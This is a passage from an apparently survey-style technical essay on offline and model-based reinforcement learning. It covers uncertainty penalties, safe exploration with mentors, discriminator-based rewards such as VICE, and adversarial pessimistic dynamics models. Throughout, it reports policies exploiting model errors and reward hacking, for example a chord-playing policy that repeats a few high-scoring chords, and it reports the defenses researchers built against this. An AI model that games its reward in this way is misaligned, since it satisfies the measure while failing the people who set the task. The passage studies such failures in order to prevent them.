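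Guo and colleagues checked the model on 50 real clips of the robot handling objects, 30 successes and 20 failures. After training on expert demonstrations alone, the model predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. When the training data also included the policy's own runs, it predicted success for only one. The number of real successes it misclassified as failures rose from two to four. The refitted model also had more data in total, which may explain part of the gain, but one would expect adding failures to the training data to sharply reduce false successes. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the two rounds, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to practice in the model.

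Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rollback* that an improving policy "moves into exactly the states the simulator has seen least". Their system trains the policy inside a model that it continuously corrects with transitions from a real robot. On pulling out blocks, tossing balls and a tabletop version of curling, its success rates were 10.67 to 11.85 points above the strongest alternative. Within eight hours of training on one robot, it outperformed the average human player at tossing and curling. These gains do not isolate the effect of refitting, because the system also searches over alternative actions from the same moment and the other methods do not.

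How often to refit is an open choice. *WoVR* (2026) refines its model with a limited set of new runs after the first stage of policy training, which minimizes human supervision and scene resets. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such loops do not determine whether a refit was worthwhile. An algorithm could keep a new model only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks.

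### When u falls but the error does not

Ross and Bagnell's theorem is about the dynamics model and does not include an uncertainty penalty. Many systems add a penalty and refit the novelty estimator on the same visits as the model. Refitting the estimator is harmless as long as the model has learned from the outcomes of those visits.

When no model in the class fits the data, refitting can create a blind spot at a state the agent visits all the time. Action C in the earlier example has a predicted return of 3.0 and a true return of 0. Suppose the model class is so limited that refitting on true outcomes lowers the prediction only to 1.5. Random network distillation, which ignores outcomes, would still drive u towards zero. Ensemble disagreement would tend to shrink too, because every member has the same limitations and would settle on a similar wrong answer. C would then score 1.5 against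 0.9 for the familiar action A, and if D were not available, the policy would choose C in every round.

An engineer can detect this problem from the recorded outcomes, because the prediction error at C stays high however often the agent goes there. Someone who monitors only u will miss it. In a noisy system, some of the error is randomness that no model could predict, so a high error does not always mean the model needs improvement.

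### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The loop gets data on C by running a policy that does C. In the toy example, this produces one bad return. Failures did no harm in the simulated helicopter task, where Ross and Bagnell ended a training run when the helicopter strayed too far from hover. The robot arm's failures also did little harm, though a person had to spend time resetting the scene.

The theorem bounds the average cost over all rounds, and a single disaster contributes less to that average as N grows. It also assumes that the system can be reset after every run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest case where this assumption fails, the Heaven or Hell problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. If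 it tries an action to find out, it may never get to use what it learns. No learning algorithm can guarantee a high reward here without another source of information.

One such source is a policy already known to be safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy trained offline or in a simulator, and refit an ensemble of dynamics models after each real episode on all the data so far. This updates the ensemble's disagreement σ along with its predictions. Besides the reward there is a safety cost, whose expected total must stay below a budget d. Before each action the algorithm checks whether

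cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s,a) < d.

Q(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then handing control permanently to the safe policy. It includes a penalty proportional to σ at every step. If the check fails, the safe policy takes over. In imagined rollouts the episode then ends with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn, so training favors policies that do better without triggering the takeover. The imagined reward also includes a bonus for high σ, which trains the new policy to seek uncertainty, even though uncertainty triggers the safe policy in the real environment. As real data accumulate, σ shrinks and the safe policy takes over less often.

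Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of σ of the prediction at every state and action. The original penalty needed the same kind of condition, and a blind spot violates it. An action like C, with a low σ and a wrong prediction, can pass the check, and the refit would correct the model only after the harm was done.

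This problem did not arise in the experiments. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the safe policy had trained on, the method stayed within its budget throughout and performed at least as well as every alternative that also stayed within budget. It also stayed safe in a navigation task, where the starting policy was trained offline on two million recorded transitions with an uncertainty penalty. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward without breaking the constraint on average over five training runs. These results support using the ensemble as a practical guide on such tasks, though five runs are too few to learn much from about rare failures.

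### Asking a mentor before acting

Another source of information is a person who can act in the agent's place. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that keeps a list of possible world-models and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability (0.95, for example), then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

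Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor choose the action. At each step, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor acts if that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor for an action goes to zero.

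Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c depends on E. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. The proof imagines a world-model identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can tell this model from the truth, so it keeps a fixed share, c, of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the agent must take the model into account, and any policy that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else or asks the mentor.

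If c·w were 0.001, β would have to be 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over helps, since it raises the probability of the true model.

For the three actions in the earlier example, this is nearly the opposite of Ross and Bagnell's loop. If the mentor would never choose C, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never choose it either, so nobody has to observe C's outcome. The same holds for D, the good action that nobody has tried. When the mentor acts, it adds the true outcome of its own choice to the data, but not the outcome of the action the agent was considering. The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among the things the mentor does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to favor heads.

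The guarantees require the true world to be in the agent's set of models, which Ross and Bagnell do not require, and computing the beliefs is intractable unless that set is very simple. The results on performance and asking hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause the disaster. This is a weaker requirement than being able to recognise a disaster in the making, because a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to spot one in someone else's plan.

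Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior comes from a class of policies that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the rate of asking can fall to zero while the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

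The 2025 paper on the Heaven or Hell problem extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent asks when its current state is far from every state it knows about, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. This requires a distance measure under which nearby states call for similar actions. If two states look close and one of them is deadly, the agent will not ask, so a blind spot in the distance measure is as harmful as one in u.

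The bound also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions n grows. Over T steps, it grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 18 trillion times as many in 21 dimensions, the number of state variables in the helicopter. This is a worst-case bound, so a real task may be much easier.

### Collecting data at the edge of the known region

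A less demanding way to limit the danger is to explore only where uncertainty is moderate. The model learns little from states deep inside the known region, and states far outside it may be dangerous, so the most useful data should lie near the boundary. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train a policy offline to collect such data and then freeze it. They avoid refitting during deployment because each update to a neural network can change the policy's behavior in untested ways. Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before deployment and use the data it collects in a later round of offline training.

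If the reward peaks where the uncertainty U(s) equals a chosen level, the policy goes to one point on the boundary and stays there, which Roknilamouki and colleagues call parking. Refitting the novelty estimator would give the agent a reason to move on, which it lacks when the policy is frozen and the reward is fixed.

They therefore reward movement instead of position. For a step Δ from state s, the added reward is

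α(s)·(∇U(s)·Δ) + β(s)·(W∇U(s)·Δ).

The gradient ∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. The weight α is positive below the chosen level and negative above it, so the first term rewards the agent for moving towards the boundary from either side. It gives no reward for moving along the boundary, where U stays constant. The matrix W turns the gradient by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards that movement. Its weight β (unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's) is largest at the boundary.

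In a two-dimensional navigation task with five random seeds, the policy circled the uncertain region and rarely entered it. When it also had a goal to reach, it first collected data along the boundary, then went to the goal near the end of the episode. A policy trained on the simpler reward stayed in one part of the boundary or passed it briefly on the way to the goal.

In two dimensions, the boundary is a curve, and a policy can go around it in only two directions. In a 21-dimensional state space, the boundary would be a 20-dimensional surface with countless directions, and a policy could circle a single loop forever. Roknilamouki and colleagues suggest training a policy to follow many different rotations and switching among them, but have not tested this.

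They also defined U with an exact formula, to separate the effect of the reward from errors in the uncertainty estimate, and they assumed that U is never smaller than the simulator's true error. A learned U that is low at C would place C well inside the boundary. The frozen policy would then get no exploration reward for visiting C, although the task reward might still lead it there because of the model's mistaken prediction.

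## Counting everything the policy visits as a negative example, as in generative adversarial networks

Outcome labels require real runs and often a way to measure success, which a robot with only camera images may lack. Membership labels require neither, so one common scheme presumes that every state the policy visits is a negative example and keeps refitting a classifier on these states. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, which researchers first used to produce images.

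### How a generative adversarial network works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted a program that makes new images resembling those in a dataset. They train two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the dataset and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. The discriminator trains to raise

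average of log D over real images + average of log(1 − D) over generated images,

and the generator trains to lower the same quantity by making images that get a high D.

For a fixed generator, one can work out the best discriminator separately for each image x. Let p_data(x) be how often x occurs among the real images and p_policy(x) how often the generator produces it. (The name p_policy anticipates the next step, where a policy replaces the generator.) The image x contributes

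p_data log D + p_policy log(1 − D)

to the total. The slope of this expression in D is p_data/D − p_policy/(1 − D), which is zero at

D = p_data/(p_data + p_policy).

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the result as a local density ratio. D is close to 1 where real images are much more common, close to 0 where generated ones are, and exactly one half where the two are equally common. Training the discriminator requires only samples of real and generated images, so neither density has to be known.

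Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, at which point D is one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. They also found a practical problem early in training, when the generator is poor and the discriminator rejects its images with near certainty. There log(1 − D) is almost flat, so it gives the generator little guidance. They suggest training the generator to raise log D instead, which has the same end point but a much steeper slope at the start. (Wasserstein networks, a later variant, replace the probability with an unbounded score.)

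### A policy in place of the generator

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts as the generator, and the states it visits act as the generated images. Trusted examples, such as photographs of a finished task or states in an offline dataset, act as the real images. The discriminator D is a success classifier when trained with the photographs and a novelty estimator when trained with the dataset, where −log D can serve as the penalty u.

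An image generator can be trained by backpropagating from D through the image to the generator's weights, but a policy usually can't, because its actions pass through an environment that the program cannot differentiate. The policy instead learns by trial and error, with log D as its reward.

Refitting random network distillation on imagined states lowers the penalty there. Refitting a discriminator raises it, because the visited states are its negatives.

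### Variational inverse control with events

Suppose a user wants a robot arm to push an object to a goal and can supply pictures of the finished task but no reward function. A simple approach is to collect other states with a random policy, train a classifier to distinguish them from the goal pictures, freeze it, and use its output as the reward. But a random policy rarely makes much progress, so its states cover little of what a trained policy can reach. The classifier can be wrong about states outside that coverage, and a trained policy tends to find the ones to which it wrongly gives a high reward.

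Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, keep refitting the classifier instead. Their method, VICE, starts from examples of success and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to separate the success examples from these records.
3. Train the policy to make success more probable according to the classifier.

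The "event" in the name is whatever the user wants to happen. The user can ask for it to happen at every time step, as in balancing, or at least once, as in reaching a goal.

The classifier has a particular form,

D(s,a) = p_θ(s,a)/(p_θ(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The program can compute π(a|s) exactly, so only the success score p_θ has to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term encourages the policy to keep its actions varied. This form takes account of how often the policy picks a once it is in s, but not of how often it reaches s. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the negatives are therefore biased, so the classifier only approximates the optimal discriminator.

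The experiment compared VICE with an offline classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, with the negatives taken from a random policy. A third method received a reward of 1 when it was actually in the goal region and 0 otherwise. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs, when the user wants the event to occur at every step.

| Task | Success examples | Offline classifier | VICE | True success signal |
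|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing a cylinder with a robot arm, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the offline classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. When the user asked for the event only once, it ended 3.93 from the goal, compared with 0.62 for VICE. The maze result is weaker evidence because its standard deviations (0.29 and 0.19) are larger than the difference between the methods.

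VICE also beat the true success signal on the two harder tasks. Fu and colleagues explain that the learned reward rises as the agent approaches the goal, whereas the true signal stays at zero until the agent reaches it. Part of VICE's gain over the offline classifier may therefore come from a better-shaped reward, not only from removing states that fool the classifier.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) later included VICE in *SERL*, a software package for training real robot arms, as one way to specify a reward. They also describe the problem of states that fool the classifier, and the same remedy of adding every visited state as a negative after each iteration. Their robot succeeded in all 100 trials on each of three tasks, but none of the tasks used VICE. They used a ground-truth reward for inserting a circuit-board component, and an ordinary binary classifier for routing a cable and moving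 an object between bins. An ordinary classifier was evidently good enough for those two tasks, where training also began from 20 human demonstrations.

### The reward for a fooling state and for a new success

The formula for D shows how refitting removes the reward for a fooling state. Suppose such a state has a density of 0.001 among the success examples, and the random policy reaches it with a density of 0.00001. An offline classifier then gives it a D of 0.99. Once the trained policy visits it with a density of 0.1, refitting lowers D to 0.001/0.101, or about 0.0099.

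| State | Density in the examples | Density in the negatives | D | Reward log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling state, negatives from a random policy | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Fooling state, negatives from the current policy | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | −4.6 |
| Success that the examples represent well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Real success that the examples almost entirely miss | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0099 | −4.6 |

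After the refit, the well-represented success beats the fooling state by 3.9, so the policy has a strong incentive to leave the fooling state. No one had to inspect that state or know it was a mistake.

But a real success missing from the examples gets the same −4.6. If someone photographs books only on the middle shelf, the classifier has no positive examples with books on the top shelf. If the policy learns to put books there, the refit lowers the reward for that, just as it does for a fooling state. The earlier action D, which was useful but absent from the dataset, has the same problem.

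### The case against presumed negatives

The assumption that the policy's states are failures is mostly right at the start of training and becomes less so as the policy improves. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn from expert demonstrations in this way and found that labelling the agent's successful episodes as negative significantly hinders learning.

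Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain that once the policy performs the task about as well as the expert, its behavior no longer distinguishes its images from the expert's. The classifier can still reduce its training error by using irrelevant details such as the lighting, which makes the reward low whatever the policy does.

Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Labelling all of these states as failures wrongly includes a loss from the successes, so they estimate that loss on the expert examples, weight it by η, the share of the policy's states that are successes, and subtract it. A bound keeps a large network from driving the remaining loss far below zero.

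With this correction, the optimal classifier becomes D = η·p_data/p_policy. If the policy always succeeds (η = 1) and visits the same states as the expert, D is 1 instead of the uncorrected 0.5. For the missed success in the table, however, D is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, close to the uncorrected 0.0099. The correction assumes that the examples represent all successes, so it raises the score of good behavior that resembles them but barely helps a new way to succeed. A network may still generalise from one shelf to another, which the formula doesn't account for.

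Xu and Denil use the same idea to decide where a learned reward model is reliable, which is close to what a novelty estimator does. Their classifier treats states with human-annotated rewards as positives and the agent's own states as unlabelled. Where its output is 0.5 or less, the agent receives zero instead of the predicted reward.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show that a better loss function cannot fully solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state s counts as a success is

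P(success | s) = P(s | success)·P(success)/P(s),

where P(s) is how often the user who supplied the examples was in state s at all. If a state is rare among the examples, the user may have gone there often and failed, or may hardly ever have gone there. Success examples and transitions alone cannot distinguish these cases, so every method needs an assumption about P(s). According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods including VICE assume, without saying so, that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's data.

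Their own method also makes this assumption but labels visited states less harshly. It trains a classifier to predict future success and gives each visited state the label γw/(1 + γw) instead of 0, where w is the classifier's current estimate of the probability of success from the next state onwards. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.8, the label is 0.44, so a new route to a known kind of success gets credit. A new kind of success, which leads to nothing in the examples, still gets a label near 0.

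On seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, this method outperformed both VICE and Xu and Denil's method. Neither baseline made any progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. Both solved a simple reaching task, which Eysenbach and colleagues used to check that they had implemented the baselines correctly.

### Balance, smoothing and questions to a person

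Engineers can reduce the errors from presumed negatives in several ways without giving them up. The simplest is to train on batches with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Suppose a user provides 80 success images and the robot then collects 19,000 states. If the classifier trained on all of them with equal weight, negatives would outnumber positives by about 240 to 1, and even a success that is equally common among the examples and the policy's states would get a D of about 0.004. Balanced batches keep it at 0.5, but they don't raise the missed success's D of 0.0099 in the table, because that figure already assumes balance.

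Regularisation makes it harder for the classifier to memorise which images came from the policy. One form, mixup, averages two images with random weights and their labels with the same weights. Training on these averages teaches the classifier to change its output gradually between known successes and presumed failures. A new success that looks like an old one should then keep some of its reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, found that mixup greatly improved performance on simulated door opening and ball picking but slightly reduced it on pushing.

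Their main proposal is to ask a person about a few selected states. At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those visited since the last question, and asks whether the task is complete. If the person says yes, the program adds the state to the positive examples, and if the person says no, nothing changes because every visited state is already a negative example.

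They first tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common rule in active learning, but the results were poor. Most uncertain states are not successes, and the policy exploits only high-scoring states, so answers about those high-scoring states are the most useful.

They tested the idea on a real robot arm that took only camera images as input, with 80 success examples per task. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

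| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task. The person labelled well under 1% of the states the robot visited. On the mug-pushing task, VICE failed in every trial without these labels and succeeded in every trial with them. Ten trials are too few to establish a success rate of exactly 100%, but the contrast with the fixed classifier is clear.

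The selection rule is best at catching states that fool the classifier. It can also find a new success, but only if that state still has the highest score when the person is next asked. A success that a refit has already pushed down to D = 0.0099 will probably never be shown to the person. Asking about a few random states as well might find it, though most of those questions would be wasted on obvious failures.

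### Live music accompaniment

The strongest recent evidence that a discriminator can counter reward hacking comes from *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). Wu, Brade and colleagues trained a policy to play chords under a melody as a musician performs it. The policy must choose each chord before it receives the melody note that goes with it.

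The system first learns to imitate written songs, then improves by reinforcement learning. The main reward comes from learned models that score how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on this reward alone learns to repeat a few simple chords that score well with almost any tune. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

Wu and colleagues therefore train a discriminator alongside the policy, with chord sequences from real songs as positives and the policy's own sequences as negatives. The policy receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D), which is high when the discriminator classifies its chords as real. Repetitive chords are easy to recognise as the policy's own, so they earn little of this reward, while chords that sound real but ignore the melody earn little of the main reward.

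A discriminator that learns too fast gives the policy no useful signal, and each discriminator update changes the reward the policy is training on, which can make training unstable. Wu and colleagues address this in two phases. For the first 200 policy updates, they train the discriminator once every five updates. After that, they train it only when the policy's average extra reward over the last three updates exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to a discriminator output D of about 0.63. This happened only 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates. The threshold also limits how much the presumed negatives can reduce the policy's reward, because the discriminator is not updated unless it already tends to classify the policy's behavior as real.

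In simulation, the policy accompanied melodies from songs outside its training data. Harmony is the share of melody notes that belong to the chord playing at the time. Diversity is an estimate of how many distinct patterns the accompaniments contain.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen collection | Diversity, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
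| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, evaluated on the test songs, diversity rose by several times its variation between runs, while harmony rose by about as much as it varied between runs. The result was similar when a second learned agent played the melody and adapted to the chords, with the discriminator raising harmony from 0.540 to 0.648 and diversity from 5.7 to 12.9.

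Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised freely with the chords. On average, they rated the system with the discriminator highest for how well the chords matched, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt. Its lead over an earlier reinforcement-learning system, ReaLchords, was statistically significant for speed and control. The simulations isolate the effect of the discriminator, but this comparison does not, because ReaLchords had also trained on only one of the three song collections and without a bonus for varied output.

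Further experiments showed that the results depend heavily on the rest of the reward. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456, because the policy began to favor realistic chords over chords that fit the melody. Without the rule-based penalties, the policy produced invalid sequences even with the discriminator in place. When the discriminator received the melody as well as the chords, diversity fell to 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorized particular pairs of melody and chords, and could therefore reject a good accompaniment just because it differed from the one in the training data.

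### Where no real sample exists

This method suits music because part of the goal is to sound like real songs, and the dataset contains more than 20,000 of them. It also suits generative adversarial networks, since their real images are samples of exactly what the generator should produce. Their training has succeeded when the discriminator D outputs one half everywhere.

A policy that reached this point against an offline dataset would only reproduce the behavior that generated the data. Offline learning usually aims to improve on that behavior, as with the half-cheetah that learned to jump from running data. A discriminator refitted on the new states the half-cheetah reached would have penalized those states along with any blind spots.

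The discriminator's training also leaves a gap. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the optimal discriminator need not be defined where neither the data nor the generator puts any samples. This does no harm in image generation, because the generator produces nothing there, but with a policy, the next blind spot may be there. The network still outputs a number for such states, and if that number is high, training will lead the policy to them before refitting can lower it.

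A discriminator would need a real sample of what follows an unfamiliar action to judge it correctly, and the dataset has none for action C. Recorded transitions show what followed the actions that someone took, so a discriminator can compare a dynamics model's predictions for those actions with real outcomes and help train the model.

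## Training the dynamics model against the policy

Many dynamics models fit the transitions in a fixed dataset about equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. Ordinary training selects one of them more or less by chance, and the policy then exploits whichever of that model's predictions are too optimistic. Training the model against the policy instead selects, from the models that fit the data, the one that gives the current policy the lowest return. This method doesn't use a novelty estimator, so it doesn't matter that action C in the earlier example had a u of only 0.1.

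### The best policy under the worst model

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, gave this idea its theory. Let V(π,T) be the return of policy π when the dynamics are T, and let T_fit be the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. The problem is to find the policy π that maximises

min V(π,T) over all models T in the set M,

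where M contains every model that satisfies

average over the dataset of TV(T_fit, T)² ≤ ξ.

TV is the total variation distance between two models' predictions for the same state and action. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The constant ξ sets how far a model may depart from T_fit.

The average is taken only over recorded states and actions, so changing the prediction for an action that nobody took does not use up any of the allowance. The worst model in M therefore predicts the worst outcome it can for that action. This makes the method pessimistic away from the data without having to measure where the data end.

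Where there are data, the constraint limits pessimism about a state-action pair much as the count-based novelty score did, with a limit that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If a pair makes up a fraction p of the dataset and the worst model departs from T_fit only on that pair, it can depart by up to √(ξ/p). With ξ = 0.0001, the prediction for a pair that makes up 1% of the data can shift by 0.1. For a pair that makes up 0.01%, it can shift by 1, which replaces T_fit's prediction entirely.

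In the earlier example, the worst allowed model leaves the familiar action A near its true return of 1.0 and lowers C and D to the lowest return it can represent, say 0. The policy therefore picks A and misses D, whose true return is 2.0. The same thing happened when C and D were marked as outside the dataset.

Action D can receive a higher predicted return if the class of allowed models is limited. For example, the dataset might contain actions on either side of D with returns of 1.9 and 2.1. If the predictions of every allowed model change gradually from one action to the next, no allowed model can fit the data and also predict a return of 0 for D.

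### What the guarantee needs

Uehara and Sun prove that, with high probability, the policy that solves this problem is nearly as good as any policy the dataset covers. The argument is a chain of three inequalities:

true return of the learned policy
≥ its return in its worst allowed model
≥ the comparison policy's return in that policy's worst allowed model
≥ the comparison policy's true return, minus a term for that model's error along its path.

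The first inequality holds if the true dynamics lie in M, since the worst model in M can't give a higher return than the true dynamics. The second holds because the learned policy has the highest worst-case return. The third requires the data to cover the comparison policy, so that a model that fits the data can't be very wrong along that policy's path.

The chain of inequalities has no term for the learned policy's own coverage. Ross and Bagnell had to run each new policy in the real system to remove that term. Here the first inequality removes it without any real runs, because the inequality holds in whichever states the learned policy visits.

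The theorem measures coverage by the largest ratio, among models in the allowed class, of average squared error along the comparison policy's path to average squared error on the data. This is how D can count as covered even though nobody tried it.

How well this works therefore depends on the class of allowed models. If the class is too narrow to contain the true dynamics, for example because the real system has a sudden drop at D, even the worst allowed model can be too optimistic. The policy can then exploit that error, and the recorded transitions may not reveal it. Widening the class reduces this risk, but it also allows more pessimistic models, which can lead the policy to avoid good actions.

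### RAMBO

The theory doesn't explain how to find the worst model among the countless neural networks that fit a dataset. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, proposed an approximate method that improves the policy and worsens the model in turn:

1. Fit seven neural networks to the recorded transitions and keep the five that best predict a held-out sample. Each network outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state and reward.
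2. Run the current policy in the model for two or five steps, starting from recorded states.
3. Update the policy and critic by soft actor-critic, with half the training batch from the dataset and half from imagined rollouts.
4. Update the model to reduce its loss, then return to step 2.

The model's loss is

λV − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions.

Reducing the first part lowers the policy's return in the model, while reducing the second keeps the model accurate on the dataset. The weight λ balances the two and is not the same λ as in the uncertainty penalty.

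To lower V, the algorithm needs to know how V changes with the model's parameters. Rigter and colleagues prove that this gradient is the average, over imagined transitions, of

[r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)] · ∇log T(s′,r | s,a).

The bracket measures how much better the sampled outcome is than the critic's estimate for that action. Suppose the critic's estimate for C is 3.0 and the model produces two outcomes, worth 3.3 and 2.7. The update makes the 3.3 outcome less likely and the 2.7 outcome more likely. The critic then trains on the new samples, its estimate drops a little below 3.0, and the next round lowers it again. This is the standard rule for training a policy by trial and error, with the sign reversed and the model in place of the policy.

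Because the imagined transitions come from the current policy, the model first becomes pessimistic in the states that policy visits. In that sense, the method refits the model on policy-visited states in every round, using labels from its own critic. The labels rest on the assumption that unfamiliar actions turn out badly.

Rigter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-dimensional task whose dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. An ordinary model predicted the best outcome for an action near 1, and the policy chose that action. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, the model still fitted the data but predicted low rewards outside the recorded range, and the policy chose about 0.3, the best recorded action.

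### How much the adversary contributed in 2022

The table gives total scores on the D4RL benchmark. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Implicit Q-learning is model-free, meaning it has no dynamics model.

| Method | 12 walking and running datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO without adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
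| MOPO (uncertainty penalty) | 413.4 | 0.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | not reported for all 12 | 378.0 |

RAMBO had the highest total of any method in the comparison on the walking and running tasks, but the 132-point gap between the first two rows overstates the adversary's importance. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings in the simulator and reported the best. One of the three had λ = 0, which switches the adversary off, and it scored best on four of the twelve datasets.

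A cleaner comparison uses their scores for individual settings. With five-step rollouts on every dataset, the total is 740 with λ = 0.0003 and 684 with λ = 0. Adversarial training raised the total by 114 points on the four one-legged hopper datasets and lowered it by 63 on the four two-legged walker datasets, while the half-cheetah scores hardly changed. So on these tasks it prevented some serious failures and caused others. A version that chose its settings without the simulator, by preferring low and stable critic estimates, scored 785.5.

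The maze tasks remained far from solved. In his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) suggests that training may be too slow to make the model pessimistic in all the necessary places before the policy reaches them. States and actions in the maze tasks have more than 50 dimensions combined, compared with about 20 in the other tasks, so there are many more such places. He had not tested this explanation, and he also thinks the model may simply have been too inaccurate.

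### Why λ was so hard to set

A λ of 0.0003 is very small for a term meant to make the method cautious. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried larger values in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On a half-cheetah dataset, the critic's estimates were about the same for λ = 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 they fell without limit, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded and training collapsed. Rigter and colleagues had seen the same two extremes and chose a value in between.

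The loss explains why the gap between them is so narrow. On recorded transitions, the log-likelihood term penalizes the distortions that the adversarial term introduces, so the two can balance. Away from the data, nothing counteracts the adversarial term, and any λ above zero keeps lowering the predictions for as long as the policy keeps visiting those regions. λ therefore controls how fast the model becomes pessimistic there, but not how pessimistic it ends up.

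Qiao and colleagues put a floor under the pessimism. For each recorded transition, their algorithm samples states within a distance ξ of the true next state and finds the lowest critic value among them. It then trains the model to predict a next state with about that value, so a larger ξ gives a more cautious model. They prove that the critic's estimate Q̂ then satisfies

Q_true − γ(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1−γ) ≤ Q̂ ≤ Q_true + γε₁/(1−γ).

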